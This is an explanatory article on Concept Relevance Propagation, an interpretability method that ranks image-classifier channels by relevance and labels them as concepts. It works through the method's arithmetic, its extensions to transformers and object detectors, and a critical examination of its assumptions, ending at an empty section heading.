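# Concept Relevance Propagation and the treatment of single neurons as concepts

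## What a concept explanation built on neurons says

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) is a method for explaining the decisions of image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. It finds the parts of a classifier's neural network that contributed most to a decision and presents each part as a concept that a person can understand, such as "fur" or "red spot". Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, working at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University of Berlin, introduced the method in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* a year later. Researchers still use CRP. Heydari, Said and colleagues apply it to drone pictures of floods in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*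 (2026), and *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to networks that take DNA sequences as input.

The simplest example in the CRP paper is a photograph that a widely used network called VGG-16 classifies as "dog". CRP's explanation of that classification has four parts. The first is a label, "fur", for one component of the network, channel 274 of a late layer. The second is a number giving that component's share of the "dog" score, which is larger than the share of a component labeled "eye". The third is a heat map of the pixels through which the fur component contributed, which spread over much of the animal. The fourth is a set of twelve patches from other pictures, chosen because channel 274 contributed most to a "dog" classification in them, which show the reader what "fur" means here. Together, the four parts amount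 to the claim that the network classified the picture as a dog in good part because of the fur. Whether that claim is justified depends on what channel 274 is and what the number measures.

### Layers, channels and scores

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of small computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors on pictures that people have labelled. The labels give only the correct final answer, so nothing in them specifies what the neurons in between should stand for.

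VGG-16 is a convolutional network, a type designed for images. The weights in a convolutional layer are grouped into small blocks called filters. The layer slides each filter across its input and computes how well the pattern at each position matches the filter. The resulting grid of activations is called a channel. Channel 274 is in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, which has 512 filters and therefore 512 channels, each a 14 by 14 grid for a picture of the standard size. After the convolutional layers come a few fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the whole layer before it. The last layer has one neuron per category, whose value is that category's output score. The category with the highest score is the network's prediction.

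Strictly speaking, each of the 196 positions in a channel is a neuron of its own. All 196 use the same weights, though, so they measure the same thing in different places: if one responds to fur in the top left corner, its neighbour responds to fur slightly further right. This is why Achtibat and colleagues take the channel as their unit in convolutional layers and keep the single neuron for fully connected layers, where every neuron has weights of its own. (Much of the literature simply calls the whole channel a neuron.)

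Because its weights are shared, a channel applies the same filter at every position, but a person might not regard everything that filter detects as one concept. A single filter could respond to both a dog's coat and the bristles of a brush, wherever they appear. The CRP paper moves within one sentence from the shared weights to the claim that one can assume "one particular concept" per channel, or per group of channels that activate together.

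### Where and what

The usual explanation of a classifier's decision is a heat map showing how much each pixel contributed. CRP extends Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), one technique for making these maps. LRP distributes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share, called its relevance.

A heat map shows where the important pixels are, but much less about what was important in them. Achtibat and colleagues illustrate this with three portraits that a network sorts into different age groups. The heat maps all mark the region around the eyes, so they give nearly the same explanation for three different classifications. They read the CRP results as showing that large irises and round eyes led to the age group 3–7, a more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows to 25–32, and wrinkles, tear sacs and a large nose to 60 and over.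 Wojciech Samek, one of CRP's developers, makes the same criticism in a press release carried by the German science news service idw, saying that pixel maps leave out the concept that made those pixels matter.

Heat maps can also mislead readers about how much each channel contributes. On the dog photograph, the ordinary map is brightest around the eye and snout, although the fur channel contributes more in total than the eye channel. This is because the eye channel's relevance is concentrated in a few pixels, while the fur channel's is spread thinly across the coat.

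An older kind of explanation has the opposite gap, because it suggests what a channel responds to but not whether the channel affected a given prediction. A researcher searches a dataset for the images that activate the channel most strongly and displays them together. Achtibat and colleagues did something similar for channel 187 of a bird classifier and got images of black and brown eyes. Those images would be the same even if the channel had played no part in classifying a particular bird.

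CRP combines the two. It runs LRP's backward pass and sums the relevance that arrives at each channel of a chosen layer, then ranks the channels for a given picture and prediction. For each top-ranked channel, it computes a conditional heat map from only the relevance that passes through that channel, and shows the map next to the channel's reference examples. Achtibat and colleagues prefer to choose these examples by relevance rather than by activation. For a picture of a Northern Flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary heat map mainly highlights the head. The CRP analysis adds two "dots" channels on the torso, a "red spot" channel and the "black eyes" channel on the head, and a stripe-like channel on the wings. The dotted texture is the most relevant feature. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the channel names rest on their subjective reading of the examples.

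CRP's output can be turned into plain prose. In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) pass it to a large language model, which names the channels and writes the explanation. For a picture that VGG-16 classifies as an American chameleon, the result is a paragraph that someone with no training can follow easily. It lists "lizards" (40.62%), "elongated shapes with distinct edges" (21.35%), "elongated green leaves or stems" (21.29%), a scaly texture (8.60%) and "circular holes or openings" (8.14%), the last of which falls on the animal's eye.

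### Four things called a concept

Researchers use the word "concept" for quite different things in these explanations. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), quotes a broad definition that includes every kind of abstraction, with colours, objects and ideas as examples. Researchers also use the word in at least four narrower senses.

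Often a concept is a set of images that people have labelled. For example, someone collects pictures with stripes and pictures without, and the difference between the two sets defines the concept before anyone looks inside the network. The default definition in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) fits this usage, since it treats a concept as something people can describe in words, such as "fluffy ear".

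A concept can also be a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of the layer's channels. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), an earlier method, finds the direction by training a simple classifier on the layer's activations to separate pictures that show the concept from pictures that don't.

Some researchers treat a group of channels as the concept. Achtibat and colleagues themselves found a cluster of channels in one layer that respond to typewriter keys, remote-control buttons and roof shingles, and they suggest the cluster covers different aspects of a shared "button" or "small tile" concept.

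A concept can also be a single channel, which is how CRP is ordinarily used. The researcher starts from a component and then looks for its meaning, whereas with TCAV they start from a meaning and look for a matching direction. Starting from the component avoids the work of labelling and can reveal things nobody thought to look for, such as a watermark that appears in many pictures of one category. However, the component may not have a tidy meaning.

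A footnote in the CRP paper gives one definition of a concept: "the abstraction obtained by generalization from particulars". On this definition, a person forms a concept by generalizing from examples, such as getting the idea of roundness from pictures of a clock and a ball. In the paper's equations, however, a concept is an index that selects a channel. Achtibat and colleagues connect the two by explicitly assuming, "for simplicity", that each channel "is associated to exactly one latent concept". Elsewhere in the paper, they allow that, in general, sets of filters encode concepts.

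Kůr and colleagues point out that CRP uses "concept" for both the channel and the thing the channel detects. This is convenient but a little risky, because a measurement made on channel 274 becomes a statement about fur without any visible step in between. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates the two. It defines the component as a function that turns a picture into a number and the concept, usually, as a description in words, and it treats how well they match as a question to investigate. Work that builds on CRP has mostly continued to equate the channel with the concept. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) does so for the deeper channels of a network, and Heydari and colleagues describe CRP as treating channels as detectors of semantic concepts.

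*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) proposes a stricter standard, under which part of a network represents a concept if it activates when instances of the concept appear, and if removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. CRP offers some evidence for the first condition through its reference examples and for the second through its relevance scores. But the reference examples are only the ones that score highest for a channel, and CRP computes relevance without removing anything.

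### The argument in five premises

Getting from "channel 274 received a large share of the relevance" to "the network called this a dog in good part because of the fur", and then to a better-informed reader, requires something like the following.

1. The reference examples show what a channel does.
2. One channel carries one concept.
3. The name given to the channel fits that concept.
4. The relevance score measures how much the network used the channel in this decision.
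5. The person who reads the explanation ends up with truer beliefs about the network.

This is a reconstruction of Achtibat and colleagues' case. They rely on each step somewhere but do not set out their case in this form. CRP is not the only method that needs these steps. SemanticLens, a later method that Fraunhofer HHI describes on its website, also collects examples for each component. It then uses CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, to interpret the examples, but they still have to be good evidence of what the component does.

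The reference examples may be poor evidence of what a channel responds to (premise 1). A gallery holds perhaps a dozen pictures out of many thousands, all from the extreme end of a ranking. On an ordinary photograph, the channel may be responding, more weakly, to something the gallery doesn't contain. Heydari and colleagues report a case that looks like this. Their car detector mistook a window on a roof for a white car, and the channel that contributed most had been described as "white vehicle side windows" based on its examples, although there was no vehicle there. The channel may well respond to window panes in general, with vehicles prominent among its examples because the training pictures contained so many. The explanation was still useful because the channel's contribution was unusually large for a white car, which marked the detection as suspect without relying on the word "vehicle".

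Premise 2 can fail in two ways. First, a channel may respond to several unrelated things. Its relevance is then a single total for all of them, and attributing that total to fur may be wrong. A reader can partly guard against this by checking whether the pixels marked in the conditional heat map lie on the coat, but the check helps less when two features occupy the same pixels, as colour and texture usually do. Second, fur may be spread over twenty channels. Channel 274's share then understates what fur contributed, and an engineer who switched the channel off to make the network ignore fur would leave most of its sensitivity to fur intact.

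A channel could have a single, definite function and still get the wrong name (premise 3). In another example from Kůr and colleagues, the third most relevant channel for a picture of a cheeseburger was named "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns", and its heat map fell on the French fries. The language model explained the mismatch by noting that fries look rather like sticks. A simpler explanation is that the channel responds to rods lying side by side, whatever their material, and that the name includes "wooden" only because the rods in the gallery happened to be wooden. The error is harmless here, but the pipeline also tells the language model to conclude that a concept is not relevant to the prediction if the named concept is nowhere in the picture. Yet the channel is only under discussion because CRP ranked it among the most relevant, so this rule rejects CRP's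 measurement on the basis of a name that is at least as likely to be wrong.

The relevance score raises a separate problem (premise 4), because it can be misleading even when the channel is correctly named. According to *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*, activations characterise what a unit detects, while CRP scores also reflect "how the downstream network uses the unit for each class". Relevance is meant to capture this use, but it comes from a rule for dividing up the model's output score, and one has to check whether each channel's share matches what would happen if the channel were silenced. The same paper warns that a unit can look highly relevant to a prediction by chance alone, and it adds statistical tests for that reason. If relevance does not track use, an explanation may list correctly named features that the network could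 have done without and omit the one that determined the prediction. The galleries would still show what the network has learned, but they would not explain this prediction.

Whether an explanation needs to name the concept a channel represents depends on its purpose. Someone can test whether a suspicious channel affects the output by switching it off, without naming the concept. But someone deciding whether to trust a classifier because it "looks at the fur" needs both the concept's name and its relevance score.

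Premise 5 concerns people, and it could fail even if the other four held. In the chameleon report, the five percentages add up to exactly 100, so they are almost certainly shares among the five channels shown, although the network's late layers have 512 channels each. A reader will probably still take "lizards (40.62%)" to mean that lizard features account for two fifths of the decision. For comparison, Achtibat and colleagues mention that the second-ranked channel in a layer accounts for 5.1% of the total absolute relevance for a picture of an alligator. Even an accurate ranking can therefore lead a reader to greatly overestimate how much a few nameable features explain. Fraunhofer HHI claims on its page *concept relevance propagation* that CRP makes complex predictions "readily interpretable to non-experts", but only experiments with non-experts can show whether their interpretations are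 correct.

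## How Concept Relevance Propagation computes a channel's contribution

CRP computes relevance the same way as LRP, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues published in 2015, except that it blocks some routes in the backward pass. Only the relevance that passes through chosen channels reaches the image.

### How LRP divides a score

Suppose that neuron j takes inputs from several neurons in the layer below. Input i has activation aᵢ, and its connection to j has weight wᵢⱼ, so it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to the neuron's sum, zⱼ. Once neuron j has a relevance Rⱼ, LRP passes this much of it to input i:

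Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

An input that supplied a third of the sum receives a third of the relevance. A neuron's relevance, Rᵢ, is the total it receives from all the neurons it feeds in the layer above. The ReLU function, which turns negative sums into zero, has a single input, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

For each neuron j, the fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ add up to one, so the total relevance in every layer equals the output score that LRP started with. This property, called conservation, means that a channel's relevance is a part of the score, measured in the same units.

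The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

- x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1
- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) = 3
- output A = 2h₁ + h₂ = 9

We can treat x₁ and x₂ as pixels and h₁ and h₂ as channels with only one position each. The output is the sum of 6 from h₁ and 3 from h₂, so h₁ has a relevance of 6 and h₂ a relevance of 3. h₁ got 2 of its 3 units from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so it passes two thirds of its relevance, which is 4, to x₁ and the remaining 2 to x₂. h₂ is the sum of 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so x₁ receives 4/3 of its relevance of 3, which is 4, and x₂ receives −1/3 of it, which is −1. Adding up the relevance each pixel receives gives a heat map of (8, 1), which sums to the output of 9.

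The relevance of x₁ is 8, but setting x₁ to zero would lower the output by 7, because h₁ would be 1, h₂ would be 0 and the output would be 2. The numbers differ because LRP divides up the computation that took place, without rerunning it with x₁ removed. How closely relevance matches the effect of removing an input in a large network has to be tested by experiment.

Real networks also have biases, which are constants in a neuron's sum that don't depend on the input. With a bias of 1, h₁ would have an activation of 4 and the output would be 11. The bias would supply a quarter of h₁'s sum, so it would receive a quarter of h₁'s relevance of 8. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), who extend LRP to newer networks in *AttnLRP*, report that Bach and colleagues treat the bias as an extra neuron. The total is then still 11 if the bias's share is counted, but the pixels receive only 9.

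### Letting relevance through chosen channels

Ordinary LRP already involves a mask. Before the backward pass, the researcher selects one output, such as "dog", and sets the relevance of every other output to zero. Without this step, the heat map is computed from all the outputs at once. Using a network that recognises handwritten digits, Achtibat and colleagues show that such a map still marks some pixels, but a reader can no longer tell from a pixel's sign whether it supports or contradicts a particular digit.

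CRP applies the same operation inside the network. At a chosen layer, it multiplies the relevance of each neuron by a number mⱼ, which is 1 if the neuron belongs to a chosen channel and 0 if it doesn't:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · mⱼ · Rⱼ

In a convolutional layer, all positions of a channel share the same mask value mⱼ, so CRP keeps or drops the whole channel. Below that layer, the backward pass continues as usual. The mask doesn't change the activations, so it affects only how the score is divided, not the prediction.

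The table gives the heat maps for the small network, with a second output, B = 2h₂ − h₁ = 3, added for comparison.

| Relevance let through | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A (ordinary heat map) | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Output A, through h₁ only | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Output A, through h₂ only | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Output B (ordinary heat map) | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Output B, through h₁ only | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Output B, through h₂ only | 8 | −2 | 6 |

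In the ordinary map for output A, x₂ looks almost irrelevant. The conditional maps show that x₂ counts for the output through h₁, with a relevance of 2, and against it through h₂, with a relevance of −1. The ordinary map shows only the sum, 1. In a photograph, a patch of pixels could likewise look unimportant even though one channel's response to it raised the score and another's lowered it.

The conditional maps for all the channels in a layer add up, pixel by pixel, to the ordinary LRP map. CRP therefore splits an LRP explanation into parts, and if the ordinary map is wrong about the network, at least one of the conditional maps will be wrong too. One shouldn't add the shares of channels from different layers, because relevance that passed through both would be counted twice.

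A researcher can set several conditions at once. Achtibat and colleagues compare conditions within one layer to a logical OR, since the mask lets relevance through if it belongs to any of the chosen channels, so choosing both h₁ and h₂ restores the ordinary map. They compare conditions in different layers to a logical AND. The heat map for "dog" and "fur" contains only relevance that started at the "dog" output and passed through the fur channel. CRP doesn't block any relevance in layers without conditions.

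The table also shows that relevance, unlike activation, depends on which output is being explained. The activation of h₁ is 3 in both cases, but its relevance is 6 for output A and −3 for output B. Achtibat and colleagues found the same pattern in the cluster of "button" channels mentioned earlier. These channels activate on similar parts of a picture, whether it shows a laptop or a remote control. When they computed relevance for "remote control", two channels for round buttons received positive scores, and one for the typical layout of a keyboard received a negative score. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. A fourth channel, whose examples mixed round and angular buttons, received little or no relevance in either case but mattered for "typewriter keyboard". Someone looking only at the activations might have merged the four channels as redundant.

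### The choice of backward rule

The basic rule assigns very large relevance values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 4 and −3.9, so the neuron's sum is 0.1. If the neuron has a relevance of 1, the rule passes 40 to the first input and −39 to the second. Values this large make a heat map unstable, and LRP has several variants that address this.

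The ε-rule adds a small constant to the size of the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the two inputs would receive 20 and −19.5, and the constant would absorb the remaining 0.5 units. In practice the constant is far smaller, so it mainly prevents division by zero. The γ-rule gives positive contributions extra weight, and the z⁺-rule ignores negative contributions.

These variants can change what an explanation appears to show. Under the z⁺-rule, h₂ in the small network would pass all 3 of its units to x₁, because only x₁ made a positive contribution. The conditional map for h₂ would be (3, 0) instead of (4, −1), and the ordinary map would be (7, 2). The total would still be 9, but the conditional map would no longer show that x₂ counted against the output. For output B, the relevance of h₁ would be 0 instead of −3, so a channel that lowered the score would appear to have had no effect.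 Both versions satisfy conservation, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Achtibat and colleagues follow earlier recommendations and apply different rules in different parts of a network. A CRP explanation depends on the choice of rules as well as on the network and the picture, so two researchers who report a channel's relevance may be reporting different quantities.

### Ranking channels

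CRP ranks the channels in a layer by their total relevance. Because relevance is conserved, the pixels in a channel's conditional heat map add up to that channel's total, except for the relevance that biases and constants absorb along the way.

The researcher chooses the layer. Achtibat and colleagues chose layers from the upper, middle and lower parts of their networks, and describe the choice as arbitrary and made for illustration. The choice still matters because, for the same output score, a lower layer is likely to produce an explanation in terms of edges and textures, and a higher layer one in terms of objects and their parts.

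In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues measured how many of the top-ranked channels a reader would have to study to cover 80% of the relevance in four networks that locate objects in pictures. Under the γ-rule, it was between 18% and 41% of the channels, or roughly 90 to 210 in a layer of 512. The share also depended on the rule. For YOLOv5, one of the four networks, it was 35% under the ε-rule and 52% under the z⁺-rule.

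### Regions and concept atlases

To show what the network used in one part of a picture, CRP adds up each channel's relevance over only the pixels in that region. This can change the channels' ranking. In the small network, h₁ has twice the relevance of h₂ for output A, but at x₁ alone they have 4 each. At x₂ alone, h₁ has 2 and h₂ has −1.

Achtibat and colleagues applied this regional ranking to a photograph of a safe. The ordinary heat map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the picture had a watermark. They summed relevance over only the watermark and obtained a short list of channels, whose reference examples mostly contained white strokes in written characters. A ranking for the whole picture would have mixed these channels with any that responded to the safe itself.

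A concept atlas repeats the regional ranking across the entire picture. The method first divides the picture into super-pixels, which are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then adds up each channel's relevance within each patch and colours the patch according to the channel with the highest total. Dots in another colour mark the channel with the second-highest total.

The atlas for the Northern Flicker agrees with the separate conditional maps about the head and torso. It also shows that "red spot" ranks second on the red stripe in the bird's tail feathers, which is easy to miss in the separate maps. This suggests that the channel responds to red patches anywhere on the bird, not specifically to the mark on its head.

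An atlas can also show how the surroundings contribute to a classification. A version of VGG-16 classified one picture as a green anole, a small lizard. The most relevant channels included one for lizard legs and heads, another that activated on the eye, and channels that Achtibat and colleagues labelled "stonewall" and "green vegetation". A third label, "grainy texture", applied to both the wall and the lizard's scales.

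The colours show only which channel ranked first in each patch, not by how much. A patch that contributed almost nothing to the score is coloured as solidly as the one over the bird's eye, so readers need the heat maps to see how much each patch contributed.

### Tracing a channel to the layer below

The same method can show which lower-layer channels supported a chosen channel most in a given picture. The researcher lets relevance through the chosen channel only, continues the backward pass for one more layer, adds up the relevance that arrives at each channel there, and ranks those channels by their totals. Repeating these steps produces a graph in which the width of each line represents the amount of relevance that flows along it.

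Achtibat and colleagues traced channel 102 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which they had labelled "animal on branch", back through the two preceding convolutional layers. They followed the two strongest connections at each step. The picture showed a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, which the network had classified correctly. Some of the channels they reached related to the branch, and they labelled these "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby". Others related to plumage, such as "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads".

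Earlier methods such as Summit also drew graphs of how channels feed into one another, but they based them on weights or on average activations across a class. A CRP graph is specific to one picture and one prediction. In a photograph of a squirrel in a tree, the strongest connections to channel 102 might come from channels for fur instead of feathers. The researchers conclude from the example that different paths through the network may activate the channel.

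The graph makes the label more plausible, since we would expect a detector of animals on branches to draw on both wood and plumage, but it doesn't establish that the channel needs both. LRP divides a sum into shares, and the shares can look much the same whether a channel responds only to the combination or to either part alone. Testing the channel on pictures of bare branches and of birds in flight would distinguish the two cases.

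### What the method costs and requires

Fraunhofer HHI divides the work into two stages. The first, done once per network, runs a collection of pictures through the network to find reference examples for the channels. The second, done for each prediction, runs one ordinary LRP pass and a masked pass for each channel of interest.

The second stage is fast. According to Achtibat and colleagues, explaining a prediction by its most relevant concepts takes time on the order of a backward pass, and a complete atlas takes seconds. Methods that cover parts of the input and observe the effect have to run the network again for each change. Dreyer and colleagues say such methods take minutes per picture for object detectors.

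CRP works on a trained network without retraining it and, unlike TCAV, needs no pictures labelled with concepts. The pictures for its first stage can come from any source. Network Dissection needs pictures in which people have labelled each region, because it compares the places where a channel activates with the outlines of known objects. ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares parts of a picture with typical examples it has learned, needs its own architecture and training procedure. A person still has to interpret the channels CRP analyses, so the method mostly postpones the work of naming concepts.

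CRP needs access to the network's weights and activations, so outsiders can't apply it to a model they can use only through a website. It also needs a backward rule for each type of layer. Achtibat and colleagues describe CRP as applicable to "(almost) any" model, and the existing rules were enough for the convolutional networks in their experiments. They also applied it to medical time series, where the filters slide along one axis instead of two. Other architectures contain operations that don't fit the basic rule, so someone first has to work out how relevance should pass through them.

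### Rules for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, are the main example. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes early versions of LRP for transformers that applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, which combine information from different positions in the input, and left out the other main component, the feed-forward blocks. A method that skips a block cannot rank its neurons, so it could not support a CRP-style explanation there.

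Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues derived rules for the operations that had caused difficulty. An attention block averages values from different positions, using weights produced by softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. If every number in a list of length N is zero, softmax still outputs 1/N for each. Part of its output therefore does not come from the input, and AttnLRP assigns the corresponding relevance to a bias term.

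The network then multiplies the attention weights by the values. The basic rule handles products of an activation and a fixed weight, and it gives all of the relevance to the activation. Here both factors depend on the input, so AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each.

Normalization layers divide activations by a measure of their spread. The most direct approximation of this step would send nearly all the relevance to a bias term and leave almost none for the layers below. AttnLRP instead treats the divisor as a constant, as earlier work had proposed, so relevance passes through unchanged. For vision transformers, it also uses the γ-rule in linear layers, because the heat maps are otherwise noisy.

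Earlier variants forced softmax to pass on all its relevance, and Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues report that most of them can become numerically unstable. Their own rule is more stable, but with it the relevance that reaches a transformer's input may add up to noticeably less than the output. A statement such as "this neuron supplied 5% of the score" therefore needs more care than in the small network above.

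AttnLRP assigns relevance to hidden neurons as well as to the input. In one experiment, the language model Phi-1.5 continued "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". Ranking neurons by relevance led the researchers to neuron 3948, a feed-forward neuron in layer 17, and the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most were about cold temperatures. To find which words activated the neuron, the researchers started a backward pass from it. This shows why the neuron activated, whereas a CRP heat map conditioned on the neuron would show what it contributed to the word "Arctic".

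They then switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another, which they had linked to sweets. The model now placed ice bears among the "sugary treats of the candy store". This shows that the second neuron can steer the model towards candy. It is weaker evidence of how much the first neuron had contributed to "Arctic", because they changed both at once.

LXT, the software for AttnLRP, offers the same kind of neuron ranking for language models. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies attention-aware LRP to forecasting transformers and averages the size of each input's relevance over many samples to estimate how strongly the forecast depends on that input. This is closer to an ordinary heat map, because it scores inputs and does not mask channels.

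*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) takes a more general approach to the problem of missing rules. Software for training neural networks already records each prediction as a graph of elementary operations. The paper's method, DynamicLRP, moves backward through that graph and applies a rule at each operation once all the relevance from later operations has arrived. The method still needs rules, but for operations that many architectures share rather than for each new kind of layer.

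### Segmentation, detection and prototypes

A classifier has one score per category, so it is clear where the backward pass should start. A segmentation network assigns a category to every pixel, and an object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box its own scores. An ordinary heat map for either kind of network often just resembles the outline or box the network has already produced. Dreyer and colleagues adapted CRP to segmentation and object detection in 2023 under the name L-CRP.

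L-CRP uses the same mask and rules and changes only the starting point. For segmentation, it starts with the chosen category's scores at the pixels where that category scored highest, and sets everything else to zero. A user can restrict the pixels further, for example to the wheels of a bus. For detection, it starts with the category score of a single bounding box. The researchers applied L-CRP to the segmentation models UNet and DeepLabV3+ and to the detectors YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. They treated every channel as a separate concept, although they say the method would extend easily to directions.

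L-CRP computes a channel's conditional heat map. Because the object's location is known, it can then measure what fraction of the positive relevance lies outside the object's box or outline. The average over several pictures is the channel's context score, which runs from 0 to 1. A high score means that the network used the channel mostly for the background. The score depends on the category. For example, a channel that responds to wavy textures can help detect a bed through its blanket, or a boat through the water around it.

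In YOLOv6, several background channels for frisbees responded to dogs. When Dreyer and colleagues edited the dog out of one picture, the detector no longer found the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels in pictures with both a dog and a frisbee lowered the frisbee score by only about 6%. The two results come from different sets of pictures, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the dog may also have influenced the detection through channels the researchers had not selected, or that the editing changed more than the dog.

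Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), another method from the same research group, compares predictions with one another. It records the relevance of each channel in a layer for many pictures of one category and groups pictures with similar patterns. The centre of each group is a prototype, a typical way the network arrives at that category. A user can then check whether a new prediction relies on the usual channels or departs from every prototype.

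## How example images give a channel its meaning

The argument's first premise is that a channel's reference examples show what the channel does. A gallery holds only about a dozen pictures from a collection such as ImageNet, the standard set of over a million labelled photographs, so what it shows depends heavily on how the software picks them.

### Ranking pictures by activation or by relevance

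Activation Maximization (ActMax) is the usual way to choose example images. It runs every picture in a dataset through the network, scores each one by how strongly it activates the channel, and keeps the top few. Achtibat and colleagues introduced Relevance Maximization (RelMax) along with CRP. RelMax scores each picture by the channel's relevance instead.

A channel has a value at each of many positions, so both methods reduce these values to one score, either by adding them up or by taking the highest. In the table, aᵢ(x) is the channel's activation at position i for picture x, and Rᵢ(x) is its relevance there.

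| | Sum over positions | Highest single position |
|---|---|---|
| ActMax | Σᵢ aᵢ(x) | maxᵢ aᵢ(x) |
| RelMax | Σᵢ Rᵢ(x) | maxᵢ Rᵢ(x) |

Ranking pictures by the sum of their activations favours patterns that cover a large area, while ranking them by the maximum favours small, intense ones. Suppose one picture produces an activation of 1 at 100 positions and another produces 20 at a single position. The first ranks higher by sum (100 against 20) and the second by maximum (20 against 1).

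RelMax also requires a choice of output, because relevance is always measured for a particular output. By default, Achtibat and colleagues use each picture's correct category, but one can also use a single category for the whole gallery. For one VGG-16 channel, the default gallery contained all sorts of objects. Separate galleries for the three categories that used the channel most (strawberries, ambulances and hens) showed berries, stripes and the fleshy growths on a hen's head, which made it obvious that the common factor was the colour red.

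A gallery for only one category is weaker evidence. The "fur" label in the dog example is based on the twelve patches where channel 274 was most relevant to "dog". These probably all come from pictures of dogs, so they don't show whether the channel also responds to the bristles of a brush.

Both methods use real photographs. An older approach, feature visualization, usually generates a synthetic picture by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the channel's activation. Judy Borowski and colleagues compared the two kinds of picture in a user study published in 2021. Achtibat and colleagues report that synthetic images tended to be abstract and harder for people to interpret than real ones, and this is one of their reasons for using real ones.

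### Cropping and masking the examples

An image usually contains much more than what the channel responded to. CRP therefore finds the position in the channel with the highest activation or relevance and crops the image to that position's receptive field, the region that can influence it. LRP can find this region with a backward rule that ignores the weights and divides relevance equally among all connected inputs. Any pixel that receives relevance is in the receptive field.

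In later layers the receptive field can cover most of the picture, so cropping may not be enough. CRP then computes a heat map for the channel within the crop, smooths it, and blacks out everything below a threshold, which Achtibat and colleagues set at 40% of the highest value.

These steps can change the name a person would choose for a channel. One gallery included a field of flowers, but the channel had responded most strongly to red and orange pots near the bottom left corner. Another included a bird with a bright red dot on its head and a drill with a striking blue spark. The crops and heat maps pointed instead to the stripes on the bird's breast and to thin, hair-like sparks beside the drill. Achtibat and colleagues admit in a footnote that the full pictures had misled them.

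However, masking depends on the accuracy of the heat map. If the heat map misses something in the image that affected the channel, the mask hides it, and readers can't notice the error.

### When a strong activation goes unused

The main argument for RelMax is that a picture can strongly activate a channel without that activation affecting the output. Achtibat and colleagues illustrate this with a ReLU neuron that has one positively weighted input and one negatively weighted input. With weights of 1 and −1, for example, the neuron computes y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

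- In one cluster of pictures, both inputs are high, with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 6. The difference is −1, so y is 0 and neither input receives any relevance.
- In the other cluster, both inputs are lower, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, so y is 2. If the neuron has a relevance of 2, x₁ receives 3 and x₂ receives −1.

To illustrate x₁, ActMax would pick the first cluster, even though the neuron above stayed silent. RelMax would pick the second.

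The example works less well for x₂. Its relevance is 0 in the first cluster and −1 in the second, so RelMax would rank the first cluster higher, though it was supposed to avoid that one. In a real network, x₂ would feed many other neurons, some of them through positive weights, and the pictures in which those neurons were active could rank highest. A RelMax gallery therefore shows how a channel supports an output, and if the channel mostly lowers scores, its gallery will consist of the exceptions where it raises them.

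An activation rarely goes completely unused in a real network, because that would mean no neuron above the channel used it. The channel is more likely to receive a low share of the relevance. For instance, a photograph of an ambulance activated one VGG-16 channel more strongly than any other picture did, but the channel received only 0.8% of the layer's total absolute relevance for that photograph.

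Achtibat and colleagues support the argument with two correlations from an intermediate layer of a ResNet, another common type of image network. The first, 0.111, is between average activation and average relevance across the positions in one channel. The positions where the channel is usually most active are therefore not, in general, the ones where it is most relevant. The second, 0.547, is between the activation and relevance of one strongly activating neuron across pictures.

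The second correlation is the one that matters for choosing examples, because a gallery is a ranking of pictures. It is moderate, so we expect the two methods to produce different but related galleries. Some correlation is inevitable because a neuron's activation is a factor in the formula for its relevance.

A drawback of RelMax is that its gallery, unlike ActMax's, depends on the backward rule used to compute relevance. RelMax also makes the first premise depend on the fourth, that relevance measures what the network used. If the relevance computed for a channel is wrong, the channel's score and example images may both be wrong, so a reader can't use one to check the other.

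### Comparing the two methods on real channels

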